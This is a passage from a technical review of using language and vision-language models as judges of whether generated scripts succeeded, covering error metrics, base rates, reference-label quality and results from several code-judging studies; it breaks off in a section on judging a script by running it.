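# Language and vision-language models as judges of whether a generated script did its task

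## What a model judge does and how its errors are counted

Language models now write many of the scripts that people use to clean data, draw charts and build web pages. Developers increasingly use a second model to decide whether each script did its task. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and call the second model a judge, or sometimes a validator. The judge reads the task and some evidence about the script, such as its source code, the text it printed or a picture of what it drew, and returns a verdict. If the evidence includes pictures or video, the judge has to be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

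He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, searched the software-engineering literature and found 42 studies that used model judges, with one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. The models most often judged generated code, which they did in 27 of the studies.

### Why the decision goes to a model

The traditional check on a program is a test, a second piece of code that runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests are easy to run but take a lot of work to write. The usual benchmark score for generated code is pass@k, which counts a task as solved if one of k attempts passes its tests. As He and colleagues point out, it demands a lot of human work on test suites and execution environments. Having people read the code scales no better. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software-engineering researchers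 agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialist knowledge it takes.

Outside benchmarks, there is often no test. Jin and Chen (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that many real code reviews have only the code and a plain-language requirement, without comprehensive tests or a formal specification. This is normal for a script that somebody will run once on one file, because testing it properly would mean working out the right answer another way, which is the work the script should save.

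Other tasks produce results that somebody must look at. *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (2026) lists poor scaling, illegible labels and misleading encodings among the faults that can't be detected from the data's structure or the code before the chart is drawn. A conventional test can confirm that an image file exists, but it is poorly suited to judging whether anyone could read the axis. However, a chart can match its reference closely and still hold the wrong data, so *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs with visual inputs or outputs, treats visual resemblance as only the first layer of correctness.

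Some evidence also favours using a judge separate from the model that did the work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models share a long task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent judge reading this evidence could have caught many of the errors. This is an estimate, because they did not add a judge to those runs and count the errors it caught. They also relied on a language model to annotate the records.

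### The parts of a judging set-up

He and colleagues define a judge as a function. It takes the type of evaluation (one candidate, a pair or a longer list), the criteria, the item to judge and, optionally, a reference solution, and it returns a result with an optional explanation and feedback. When the question is whether one script worked, it helps to divide the set-up instead into the task text, the evidence, the question put to the model, the judge model and the verdict rule, which turns the model's answers into a pass, a fail or a score.

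*IChart2Code* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all five parts. The task text asks for a web page with an interactive chart and comes with the data and a screenshot to imitate. To gather evidence, an automated browser opens the page, takes a picture, performs the requested clicks and hovers, and records what changes. The question is a list of yes-or-no items written for that task, about 28 on average, covering the data, the appearance and the interactions. The judge model is Qwen3.6-Flash. The verdict rule starts with four mechanical tests: the page must load offline, raise no critical error, render visibly and show a chart that isn't blank. A page that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score in each category is the share of items the judge passed.

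The verdict rule greatly affects the results a paper reports. When Zhang and colleagues analyse failures, they use a second rule, under which a chart fails a category if it fails any single item in it. Under that rule, 41.3% of the charts that passed the gate fail on appearance, although many of them would earn a respectable fraction under the scoring rule. *Raiven* (2026), a system for writing visualizations, counts a screen that shows only a "loading" message as a crash and sets the score to zero, whatever the code attempted. When the *PlotCraft* (2025) pipeline collects charts for training data, a chart must meet all four requirements on a compliance checklist and also earn at least 6 of 10 points for visual quality, with no zero on any quality item. A correct but ugly chart can fail that rule, so a failure does not show whether the script did its task.

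### One task, four scripts

Suppose a user has a file, sales.csv, in which each row holds the date and amount of one order. The orders run from January 2024 to December 2025. The task is to read the file and save a bar chart of total sales for each month of 2025. The user receives four scripts for this task.

- The crash: the script looks for a column named "Date", but the column's name is "order_date". Python stops with an error and no image appears.
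- The blank image: the script draws the bars, then opens a new, empty figure and saves that one. The run ends normally and leaves a white rectangle.
- The wrong sums: the script groups orders by month and never filters by year, so the January bar adds January 2024 to January 2025. The chart has twelve neat bars with the right labels and the wrong heights.
- The odd but correct script: it avoids the usual data library, reads the file line by line, adds each amount to one of 24 numbered slots and plots the last twelve. The totals are right.

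A judge should reject a script that crashes, produces a blank image or gets its sums wrong, and accept one that does the task correctly in an unusual way. How easily it can do this depends on the input it receives.

| Script | Source code alone | Execution output | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Caught only if the judge knows the column names | Caught: error message and failing exit code | Caught, as a missing file |
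| Blank image | Caught by a careful reading | Missed: normal exit, and a file exists | Caught at a glance |
| Wrong sums | Caught only if the judge knows or suspects that the file covers two years | Caught only if the totals are there and the judge has something to compare them with | Missed: the bars look plausible |
| Odd but correct | Nothing to catch, but a real risk of rejection | Correct totals favour acceptance | Looks normal |

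No column is enough by itself. The wrong sums are the hardest errors to catch because doing so takes a fact from outside the script. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes one way to supply it, in which a model compares the rendered chart with statistics from a separate analysis of the same data. This helps as long as the separate analysis doesn't make the same mistake, such as leaving out the year.

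All four scripts have counterparts in the literature. In *Does It Run and Is That Enough?*, Ford and Rios (2025) found that about 15% of text-to-chart scripts fail to run, even when the models have had extra training on the task. Feeding error messages back to a model for repair reduced this to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,508 interactive charts, of which 19.1% failed the first check.

Strong models also produce blank images. *PlotCraft* traces one from GPT-5 to a conflict within Matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library. The script turned on an automatic layout engine and then attached a legend to the figure as a whole. The engine could not fit everything and shrank the plots to nothing. *Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs* (2026) shows a radar chart with its title and legend in place but almost nothing plotted, which a mechanical check for an all-white image would miss.

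Many failed runs return wrong results that look normal. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 data-analysis runs that had scored zero with one agent system, DS-STAR, and found that 405 of them (69.8%) had delivered normal-looking, incorrect results without reporting any failure. In one run, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them with no pairing condition, which gave a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five. Date columns can also cause errors. *DataSage* (2025) describes a script that joined a sales table with dates stored as text to a table with proper dates and got an empty result. Some calculation errors are visible in the chart. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) reproduces a chart whose script ran but never aggregated by period, so the lines pile up on one another.

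Jin and Chen gave GPT-4o correct solutions to MBPP, a set of small Python problems, and asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on each. It rejected 35.9% of them.

### Counting the errors

To measure a judge's errors, researchers collect scripts and give each a reference label, which records whether they believe the script did its task. Each script then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and the judge's verdict.

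| | Script works | Script fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | A | B |
| Judge rejects | C | D |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

- The false acceptance rate is B / (B + D), the share of failing scripts that the judge passes.
- The false rejection rate is C / (A + C), the share of working scripts that the judge fails.
- Precision of acceptance is A / (A + B), the share of accepted scripts that really work.
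- Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is (A + D) / N, where N is the total number of scripts.
- The base rate is (A + C) / N, the share of all the scripts that work.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two raters who never looked at the scripts would still agree sometimes, and often if both nearly always said "works". Let p be the observed agreement and q the agreement expected by chance, which is the share of scripts the judge accepts times the share that work, plus the share it rejects times the share that fail. Kappa is then (p − q) / (1 − q), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *PlotCraft*, a Claude judge and human raters reached a kappa of 0.50 on whether a chart completed its whole task and 0.39 on whether elements overlapped.

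Papers differ on which class they call "positive". Jin and Chen use it for correct code, so in their tables a false positive is a false acceptance. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) uses it for a flagged bug, so a false positive there is a false alarm against good code. A reader who assumes that "false positive rate" means the same thing in both papers will confuse accepting bad code, which is dangerous, with rejecting good code, which is annoying. Recall and specificity also depend on which class is positive. When "works" is the positive class, recall is one minus the false rejection rate and specificity is one minus the false acceptance rate.

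Precision and recall alone do not determine the false acceptance rate, which also depends on the share of items that truly passed. Zhang and colleagues, with a pass as the positive class, report a precision of 0.858 and a recall of 0.913 for their judge's item-by-item verdicts. Those figures imply that the judge accepted about 15% of the failing items if half of all items truly passed, and about 35% if 70% did.

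### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 10%. If it evaluates 1,000 scripts and 500 of them work, it accepts 450 working scripts and 50 failing ones, so 90% of the scripts it accepts work. If the tasks are harder and only 100 of the 1,000 scripts work, it accepts 90 working scripts and 90 of the 900 failing ones, so only half of the scripts it accepts work. Its error rates and its 90% agreement with the reference labels are the same in both cases.

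| Judge | Working scripts in 1,000 | Accepted | Precision of acceptance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error on each side | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% error on each side | 100 | 180 | 50% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 10% error on each side | 900 | 820 | 98.8% | 90% | 0.59 |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |

With base rate w, false acceptance rate f and false rejection rate r, the precision of acceptance is w(1 − r) / [w(1 − r) + (1 − w)f]. When only one script in ten works, getting precision back up to 90% requires a false acceptance rate of about 1.1%, a ninth of this judge's rate. In the second row, the judge passes 180 scripts when only 100 work, so the raw share it passes is a biased estimate of the true success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) aims to correct this bias.

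The judge in the last row accepts every script without checking it. Its agreement matches that of the genuine judge above it because most of the scripts work. Some real models also give every item the same verdict. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on accepting or rejecting reproductions of charts, about half of which were good. DeepSeek-VL accepted every chart and scored 49.5%, and Molmo rejected every chart and scored 50.5%. The balanced set made both failures visible in the scores. If 95% of the charts had been good, DeepSeek-VL would have scored 95% by accepting them all.

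Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue from cases like this that agreement is the wrong measure for choosing a judge. In one example, 8.3% of the items are violations. One judge misses 24% of them and another misses 43%, yet the second has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it wrongly flags fewer of the many items that aren't violations. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of working items a judge accepts and the share of failing items it rejects. It doesn't change when the base rate changes or the labels are swapped, and a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. They also object to kappa because it changes with the base rate (in the table above, it falls from 0.80 to 0.59 for an unchanged judge) and corrects for chance where the truth is already known.

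The argument for balanced accuracy concerns comparing models by how often they succeed. If a judge accepts working scripts at rate t and failing ones at rate f, the gap it reports between two models' success rates is the true gap multiplied by t − f, and balanced accuracy ranks judges by that factor. In a simulation of 100,000 cases, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which includes judges worse than a coin toss, so the advantage may differ in size for real judges.

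Someone who intends to run every script the judge accepts needs a different figure, the precision of acceptance. That figure should change with the base rate, because the risk does too. Papers should publish the two error rates separately so that readers can apply their own base rate.

### Where the reference labels come from

These calculations assume that the reference labels are correct. The labels come from tests, people, checks on what a run left behind, and defects that researchers planted, and all of these sources produce some wrong labels.

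Tests can be too weak to catch a failed script, which can make a good judge look worse than it is. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that an empty function passes the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems in the CoderEval benchmark. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 scripts fail at their task and the tests wrongly pass 20 of them. A perfect judge rejects those 20, but they appear in the table as false rejections.

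Human raters disagree, though clear instructions help a good deal. Crupi and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.2 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) between developers who had rated code summaries in an older collection. They judged those ratings unfit to use as ground truth and built their own collection with written guidelines, where agreement reached 0.81 on how well summaries of Java code covered the content. Rating a summary is more subjective than deciding whether a script ran properly, so agreement on scripts is probably higher than 0.2. For the yes-or-no chart items, Zhang and colleagues had three people label each one independently and then settled the disagreements. Even careful people can miss the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 hand-built runs in one public collection, a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding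 software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. The human labelers had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

A state check inspects what the run left behind, such as a table, a database or a browser page, and compares it with what should be there. This can catch errors that are otherwise hard to see. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), which had models prepare data from a long-running survey, the weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed; only a cell-by-cell comparison with the reference dataset revealed the errors. But the reference dataset also reflects someone's choices, so a strict comparison can mark a defensible alternative as an error. For ethnicity, the best model used category labels from earlier rounds of the survey, while the reference dataset used more general ones from later rounds, and the model's regression results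 still matched the reference results exactly.

Planting a defect in a working program, known as a mutation test, lets the researcher know what was changed, but the change may not break anything. *Delulu* (2026) began with about 40,000 pairs of correct and supposedly faulty code completions from a language model, and warns that some of the "faulty" ones may prove valid when run. A judge that correctly accepts one of these is marked wrong. Wu and colleagues had a model plant single defects in charts, then had five experts remove the pairs that were ambiguous or contained several defects, which left 1,003 of the 5,180 pairs. The remaining pairs are somewhat artificial. Wu and colleagues note that real model outputs often contain several errors at once, so a judge's success rate on isolated defects may not hold for real scripts.

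## Judging from the source code alone

The easiest judge to set up is given only the task text and the source code. Nobody has to install libraries, supply the input file or risk running unknown code. But the model must infer from the task what a correct result looks like, work out from the code what the program would produce (usually on input it has to imagine), and decide whether any difference between the two matters.

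All three steps can go wrong on the sales chart. The task doesn't say whether a month without orders needs an empty bar, so a judge may invent a rule about it. It may assume the file holds only 2025 orders and conclude that the script with the wrong sums produces the right totals. It may also trace the odd but correct script accurately and still fail it for its method.

Models often trace only how a program runs in the ordinary case. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models read programs and decided whether they could violate a property such as memory safety, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified their mistakes. In 44% of the 1,069 missed violations, the model had analysed the code but never considered the input or path that triggered the fault. Faulty reasoning accounted for 19% of the missed violations and 49% of the 148 false alarms.

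Other facts aren't in the code at all. *Delulu*, the collection of correct and faulty code completions, had four models, including GPT-5.2, judge each completion by reading it. They did worst on imports, the lines that load outside packages. Every model judged both the real and the invented import correctly in fewer than 56% of pairs, and GLM-4.7 did so in 17%. The unconfirmed labels probably make these figures somewhat too low. Even so, a judge can't determine whether a package exists by tracing the code, while running it would show this immediately.

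### Matching descriptions of a Bash script

One response is to make the judge do the steps separately and in writing. Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, did this for Bash, the command language administrators use for many of their scripts. Tests for such scripts take a lot of work because the result depends on the state of the machine. A conventional checker, ShellCheck, tests the syntax before the judge starts.

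1. From the task, it lists the functions that the script must perform.
2. From the script, it writes a full description of what the script does.
3. It compares the description with the list in both directions, and accepts the script if they match.

The second version of the method, called logic representation, changes step 2. The model translates the script into pseudocode, an outline of its logic without the Bash syntax, and then checks whether the pseudocode covers everything on the list.

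In the worked example, the task is to find which group of users owns the most files under the directory /home. The model's list has five items: check that /home exists, list all the files, get the group of each, count the files per group, and pick the highest count. The script does all of this, and the judge correctly accepts it. But the task doesn't ask for the first item. A script that skipped the check would still find the group, yet it would lack a "required" function. The accepted script also stops with a message if it finds no files. That step isn't on the list, so the judge evidently applied the reverse comparison loosely.

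Step 2 is the weak point, because a description of code easily turns into a description of what the code seems meant to do. For the script with the wrong sums, a natural description would be "adds up the orders for each month and draws a bar for each total", which matches the task almost word for word. Vo and colleagues list the ability to write accurate descriptions among their method's assumptions.

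They tested it on 150 tasks in three sets of 50, with reference labels from running the scripts. The method beat ICE-Score, an earlier judging prompt, by up to 8%. Matching descriptions did slightly better than matching pseudocode, and combining the two often helped a little more. The judge's comments also helped models repair their scripts. On system administration tasks, they raised GPT-4o's success rate from 72% to 82%, compared with 76% when it used its own criticism. On the other two sets, Llama 3.3 70B did better with its own criticism than with the judge's. Each script in a set of 50 counts for two percentage points, so many of these differences amount to only a few scripts.

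Splitting a verdict into parts can also make it much less accurate. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one subtly buggy. When asked directly which solution was correct, the judges were right 73.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 20.7% with MARCH, a published procedure in which one copy of the model assesses a solution, a second splits the assessment into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the assessment. It fell because MARCH rated most pairs as ties. In 76.6% of comparisons it produced the same questions for both solutions, and the checker agreed with 80.7% of all claims.

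MARCH works well when the checker can look things up in retrieved documents, but here the checker had only the code that the first copy had already read. When Aly and colleagues withheld the comparisons with identical questions, accuracy on the remaining half rose to 36.9%, still far below the accuracy of asking a single direct question.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) imposes a stricter structure on the tracing step. A model compares two patches (proposed code changes) without running them, and must fill in a template with its premises, a written trace of each test and a formal conclusion. The template makes it harder for the model to assert that code works without showing how, but the method needs tests to trace, which a one-off script usually lacks.

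### Eight judges and a benchmark with faulty tests

Crupi and colleagues ran the largest early experiment on judging code from its source alone. They tested eight models as judges: three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. These models are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' careful labeling is still worth copying.

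They used CoderEval, which has 230 Java and 230 Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. They audited the tests first and removed 86 of the 460 problems. The reference solution failed its own tests in 20 Java and 39 Python problems. An empty function passed in the nine Java problems already mentioned, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero or null, passed in another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. An audit like this catches only the weakest tests, and the researchers later found a few more cases of code wrongly labelled as working.

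The eight models then wrote solutions to the remaining problems. They judged each other's solutions and the human reference solutions, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. Each judge saw the description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the candidate code. GPT-4-turbo did best overall.

| GPT-4-turbo as judge | Wrong functions accepted | Correct functions rejected | Kappa |
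|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 50% | 28% | 0.21 |
| Python | 35% | 54% | 0.10 |

In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was weak evidence that a function was correct. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, did worse, accepting 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no usable verdict for 22% of the Python functions.

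Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the errors from all eight models. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had missed a bug. In 32% it lacked context, such as the need to use a particular object from the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections (33%) was that the judge criticized a statement the function didn't contain, or said a feature was missing when it was present. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only functions that rely on nothing outside the standard library, so missing context explains less than these figures suggest.

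### Correct and buggy programs under three prompts

Jin and Chen gave each task one correct and one buggy program with the same requirement text, so that they could easily count both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted programs. The more than 700 tasks come from MBPP, HumanEval (164 short Python functions) and QuixBugs (40 algorithms with known defects). Five models judged every program under three prompts. The direct prompt asks only for a yes or no. The second asks for a verdict and then a short explanation. The full prompt asks for a verdict and, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected program.

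| Model | Prompt | HumanEval: false acceptance | HumanEval: false rejection | MBPP: false acceptance | MBPP: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 2.4% | 26.2% | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| | Explain | 0% | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% |
| | Full | 0% | 73.2% | near 0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct | 8.5% | 25.6% | 10.3% | 34.7% |
| | Explain | 7.3% | 23.2% | 11.1% | 35.1% |
| | Full | 5.5% | 34.1% | 7.7% | 39.6% |
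| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 2.4% | 26.2% | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| | Explain | 1.2% | 34.1% | 6.9% | 55.7% |
| | Full | 0.6% | 36.0% | 5.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 17.1% | 57.3% | 3.6% | 74.7% |
| | Explain | 6.7% | 86.6% | 0.4% | 91.9% |
| | Full | 6.1% | 84.1% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Direct | 6.7% | 35.9% | 5.3% | 60.9% |
| | Explain | 14.6% | 31.1% | 7.1% | 47.8% |
| | Full | 4.9% | 48.8% | 4.3% | 74.3% |

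Every model rejected at least a fifth of the correct programs, whatever the prompt. Asking GPT-4o for explanations and fixes cut false acceptance to almost nothing, but on HumanEval it raised false rejection from 26.2% to 73.2% and lowered balanced accuracy from about 86% to 63%. This made GPT-4o a worse judge for most purposes. On MBPP, the full prompt prevented at most 19 false acceptances and added 267 false rejections.

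The full prompt could still suit someone who can easily generate more candidates and badly wants to avoid running a bad one. They would discard three in four good scripts but could largely trust the rest, provided the bad scripts had bugs like those in this experiment. Even then, zero errors in 164 programs is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

When the prompt asked for an explanation, Gemini's error rates barely changed and Mistral became more lenient. On QuixBugs, false acceptance was much higher for some judges. Under the direct prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs, Gemini 22.5% and Claude 5%.

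Models usually do better when they reason before answering, but these prompts request the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't inform it. Asking for reasons therefore changes only the request that the model reads, yet the answers get worse. In the full prompt, only a "no" leads to further work, and most of the text is about finding and fixing faults. That may suggest to the model that there are faults to find, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that code judges are sensitive to task format and prompt design.

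Small differences in error rates between prompts deserve little weight. When Jin and Chen used the full prompt again in a later experiment, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0%, and Gemini's fell from 34.1% to 25.0%. GPT-4o's changed by less than three points, too little to cast doubt on the prompt's large effect on that model. Verdicts on identical code also sometimes differed between calls in *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), where Claude judges were given only a programming problem and a candidate solution.

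### What the judges complained about

Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 cases in which the judge rejected a correct program and gave an explanation, grouping them by the fault described in the explanation. Four categories covered 87.2% of these cases.

| Claimed fault | Share | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Asserts that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without an example that would show it |
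| Added requirement | 14.1% | Fails the program for breaking a rule that the task never stated |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | Claims an off-by-one mistake where the code is right |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | Takes the task to mean something else |

The remaining categories include worries about extreme inputs, demands for stricter input types than the task requires, imagined crashes, rounding, speed, style, and explanations too vague to classify. Complaints about speed and style were rare. Most of the judges' errors were about what the code did or what the task asked for.

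A judge that reports a logic error should be able to give an input, the output the program would produce and the output the task requires. Jin and Chen recommend asking for all three, along with the clause of the requirement that the program violates. They didn't test this recommendation, but someone can run the program on a concrete input to check the reported error.

The explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. GPT-4o, acting as a grader, compared the explanations for correctly rejected programs with the known defects. Under the full prompt, the explanations described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of cases for every model and benchmark, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is easy to describe correctly because "gives incorrect output" fits most bugs. Classifying the type is partly subjective. In one example, a loop that should stop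 at zero stops at 12, and the judge classified this as missing logic, while the bug was labeled as a wrong value.

Some of the models' explanations contradicted their verdicts, which anyone reading only the yes or no would miss. GPT-4o's contradictions were nearly all rejections followed by an argument that the code was fine, while Gemini's were mostly acceptances followed by a list of faults.

### Running the suggested fix

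Jin and Chen also propose a filter to overturn false rejections. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

- Both programs pass and behave alike: the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to yes.
- The original passes and the fix fails: the judge "repaired" a working program and broke it, and the verdict again becomes yes.
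- The original fails and the fix passes: the bug was real, and the rejection stands.
- Both fail: the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and lets the judge try again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

False rejection, averaged over the five models, fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly in most cases. It rose from zero to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, and by 2.5 points for four of the five models on QuixBugs.

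These gains overstate how well the method works, because the filter runs the original program on the benchmark's own tests, which comes close to looking up the reference label. A user who has those tests hardly needs a judge. Other users would have to rely on the tests that GPT-4o writes, and Jin and Chen don't report how well the filter works with those alone. The underlying idea is still sound, because a suggested fix, unlike a vague complaint, provides a second program whose behaviour anyone can compare with the original's.

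### Why the two studies lean in opposite directions

GPT-4-turbo was too lenient and GPT-4o too strict on the headline figures, but the results conflict less when only Python is compared. GPT-4-turbo leaned towards acceptance in Java but rejected more than half of the correct functions in Python, the language of all Jin and Chen's programs.

The bad programs also differ. In CoderEval they were mostly models' own failed attempts at the task, while in Jin and Chen's sets they are otherwise sound programs with a specific defect, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. Crupi and colleagues also tested planted defects, making one random change in each of 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. The same model had accepted half of the failed attempts in Java. A planted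 defect probably stands out because the code around it is right, whereas a failed attempt can be a coherent program for a slightly different task.

Some of that vigilance was a general tendency to reject code. The researchers also rewrote the 332 functions without changing their behaviour, for instance by replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo had accepted every original, but it rejected 21% of the Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. Without such harmless rewrites, a mutation test overstates how well a judge detects bugs if that judge rejects code too readily.

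The correct programs also differ between the studies, since Jin and Chen used only reference solutions written by people, while most of Crupi and colleagues' functions came from models. Every human-written function in the Java set passed its tests, yet the published bias figures imply that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of them, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions. (It showed only a negligible preference for its own code over that of other models.) A benchmark of human solutions will therefore make such a judge look stricter than it is with generated code.

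Prompts probably contribute. Crupi and colleagues' main results come from a prompt that makes the model reason before it answers, whereas Jin and Chen have the model answer first and then reason. Across four prompts, GPT-4-turbo's kappa in Java ranged only from 0.15 to 0.21. However, kappa combines both kinds of error, so a prompt can reduce one and increase the other while kappa stays much the same.

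Some of the judges' measured errors may also come from the labels. In CoderEval, a test can fail a function over something the description leaves unclear, and a judge that accepts the function has read the description reasonably. Jin and Chen's buggy programs have known defects, but their correct ones follow one reading of the requirement, and a judge may reasonably prefer another. MBPP usually describes its tasks in a single sentence, and all five models rejected more correct programs there than on HumanEval under all three prompts, which is consistent with vague requirements causing some of the rejections.

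No experiment has run the same models and prompts on both sets of programs, so we don't know how much each of these differences matters. Problem difficulty may matter as much as any of them. The direct judge that Aly and colleagues tested was right on 94.3% of easy problems but only 45.1% of hard ones, no better than chance.

### Newer models

Later models are clearly better at this, though tests of current models on whole scripts are rare. One careful measurement tested specifications rather than scripts. A specification is a logical statement of which inputs are valid and which outputs are right, which a program called a verifier can use to prove that code is correct. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had gpt5.3-codex write specifications for programming-contest problems and then judge them from the problem statement, a few sample tests and the specification's text.

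| gpt5.3-codex as judge | Good specifications | Bad specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Rejected | 26 | 142 |

The false acceptance rate is 25.7% and the false rejection rate is 7.7%. Kappa comes to about 0.68, far above GPT-4-turbo's 0.21, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Still, about one in seven accepted specifications was wrong.

The labels for the bad specifications are unusually reliable because each specification fails a concrete test. Contestants wrote many of the tests to break each other's programs, and the tests expose errors that are easy to miss when reading the code. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1, but gpt5.3-codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6. For another problem, which asks for the best rectangle that a set of sticks can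 form, the model wrote a helper function to compare rectangles but never used it. A judge that matches a description of the code to the task could easily see the helper function and assume that the comparison happens. gpt5.3-codex also judged its own specifications, so misreading a problem could affect both the specification and the verdict.

The best recent evidence on actual scripts comes from *Solver to System* by Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), who collected 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They made a copy of each that still runs but gives physically wrong results, by flipping a sign, adding a false term or disabling a step. Varying the comments and variable names brought the total to 256 scripts. The judge received no task description and had to infer from the code which physical system its author meant to simulate.

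Gemini 3.7 Flash, with its thinking set to high, reached 93% accuracy by reading alone. Letting it run and modify the script added only 1.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking started lower and gained 9.3 points. When the stronger model correctly rejected a script, it always named at least one real defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking missed every real defect in 31% of its correct rejections. (Another model graded these explanations, and a human expert agreed with it on this point in 19 of 20 cases.)

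Most of the remaining errors were rejections of valid scripts. After running the code, Gemini 3.7 Flash at the high setting accepted 4 of the 128 broken scripts, and its overall accuracy implies that it rejected about 9 of the 128 valid ones. Berman and colleagues suggest this happens because their solvers are textbook versions that take shortcuts, so a model can find a real weakness in a solver that is still valid. This resembles the added requirements in Jin and Chen's taxonomy. The judge has to know what standard a valid script must meet, and that standard isn't in the code.

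The 93% may not hold for other kinds of script. The 256 scripts are variants of 32 originals, which average 58 lines and solve famous equations. The researchers also chose defects with large consequences, such as values that grow without limit. The result shows that a current model can trace a short script well when the intended behaviour is familiar, but a script that cleans one company's sales file has no textbook version to compare it with.

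Failures that another check has already missed are much harder to catch. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a large web framework. All of the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, which a code-only judge cannot do, but they still accepted between 45% (Opus 5.5 at high effort) and 78% (Haiku 5.5 at low effort) of the wrong patches. Across all settings, they rejected the correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%.

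Labels account for some of this, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original request may not require what the stricter test checks. Selection probably accounts for much of the rest, since the ordinary tests had already removed the patches with obvious faults. A judge's false acceptance rate on scripts with flipped signs is therefore a poor guide to how often it will accept wrong scripts that look right.

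## Running the script and judging its output

Running a script lets a judge observe behavior it would otherwise have to infer from the code. The script usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can't damage anything if it's faulty.

### What a run leaves behind

The first piece of evidence is the exit code, a number a program returns when it stops. Zero means the program ended without reporting an error. Any other number signals a failure, but the cause may be the sandbox rather than the script. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the official reference solutions to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and 22 failed the tasks' own tests. The researchers attributed these failures to their own set-up and dropped those tasks.

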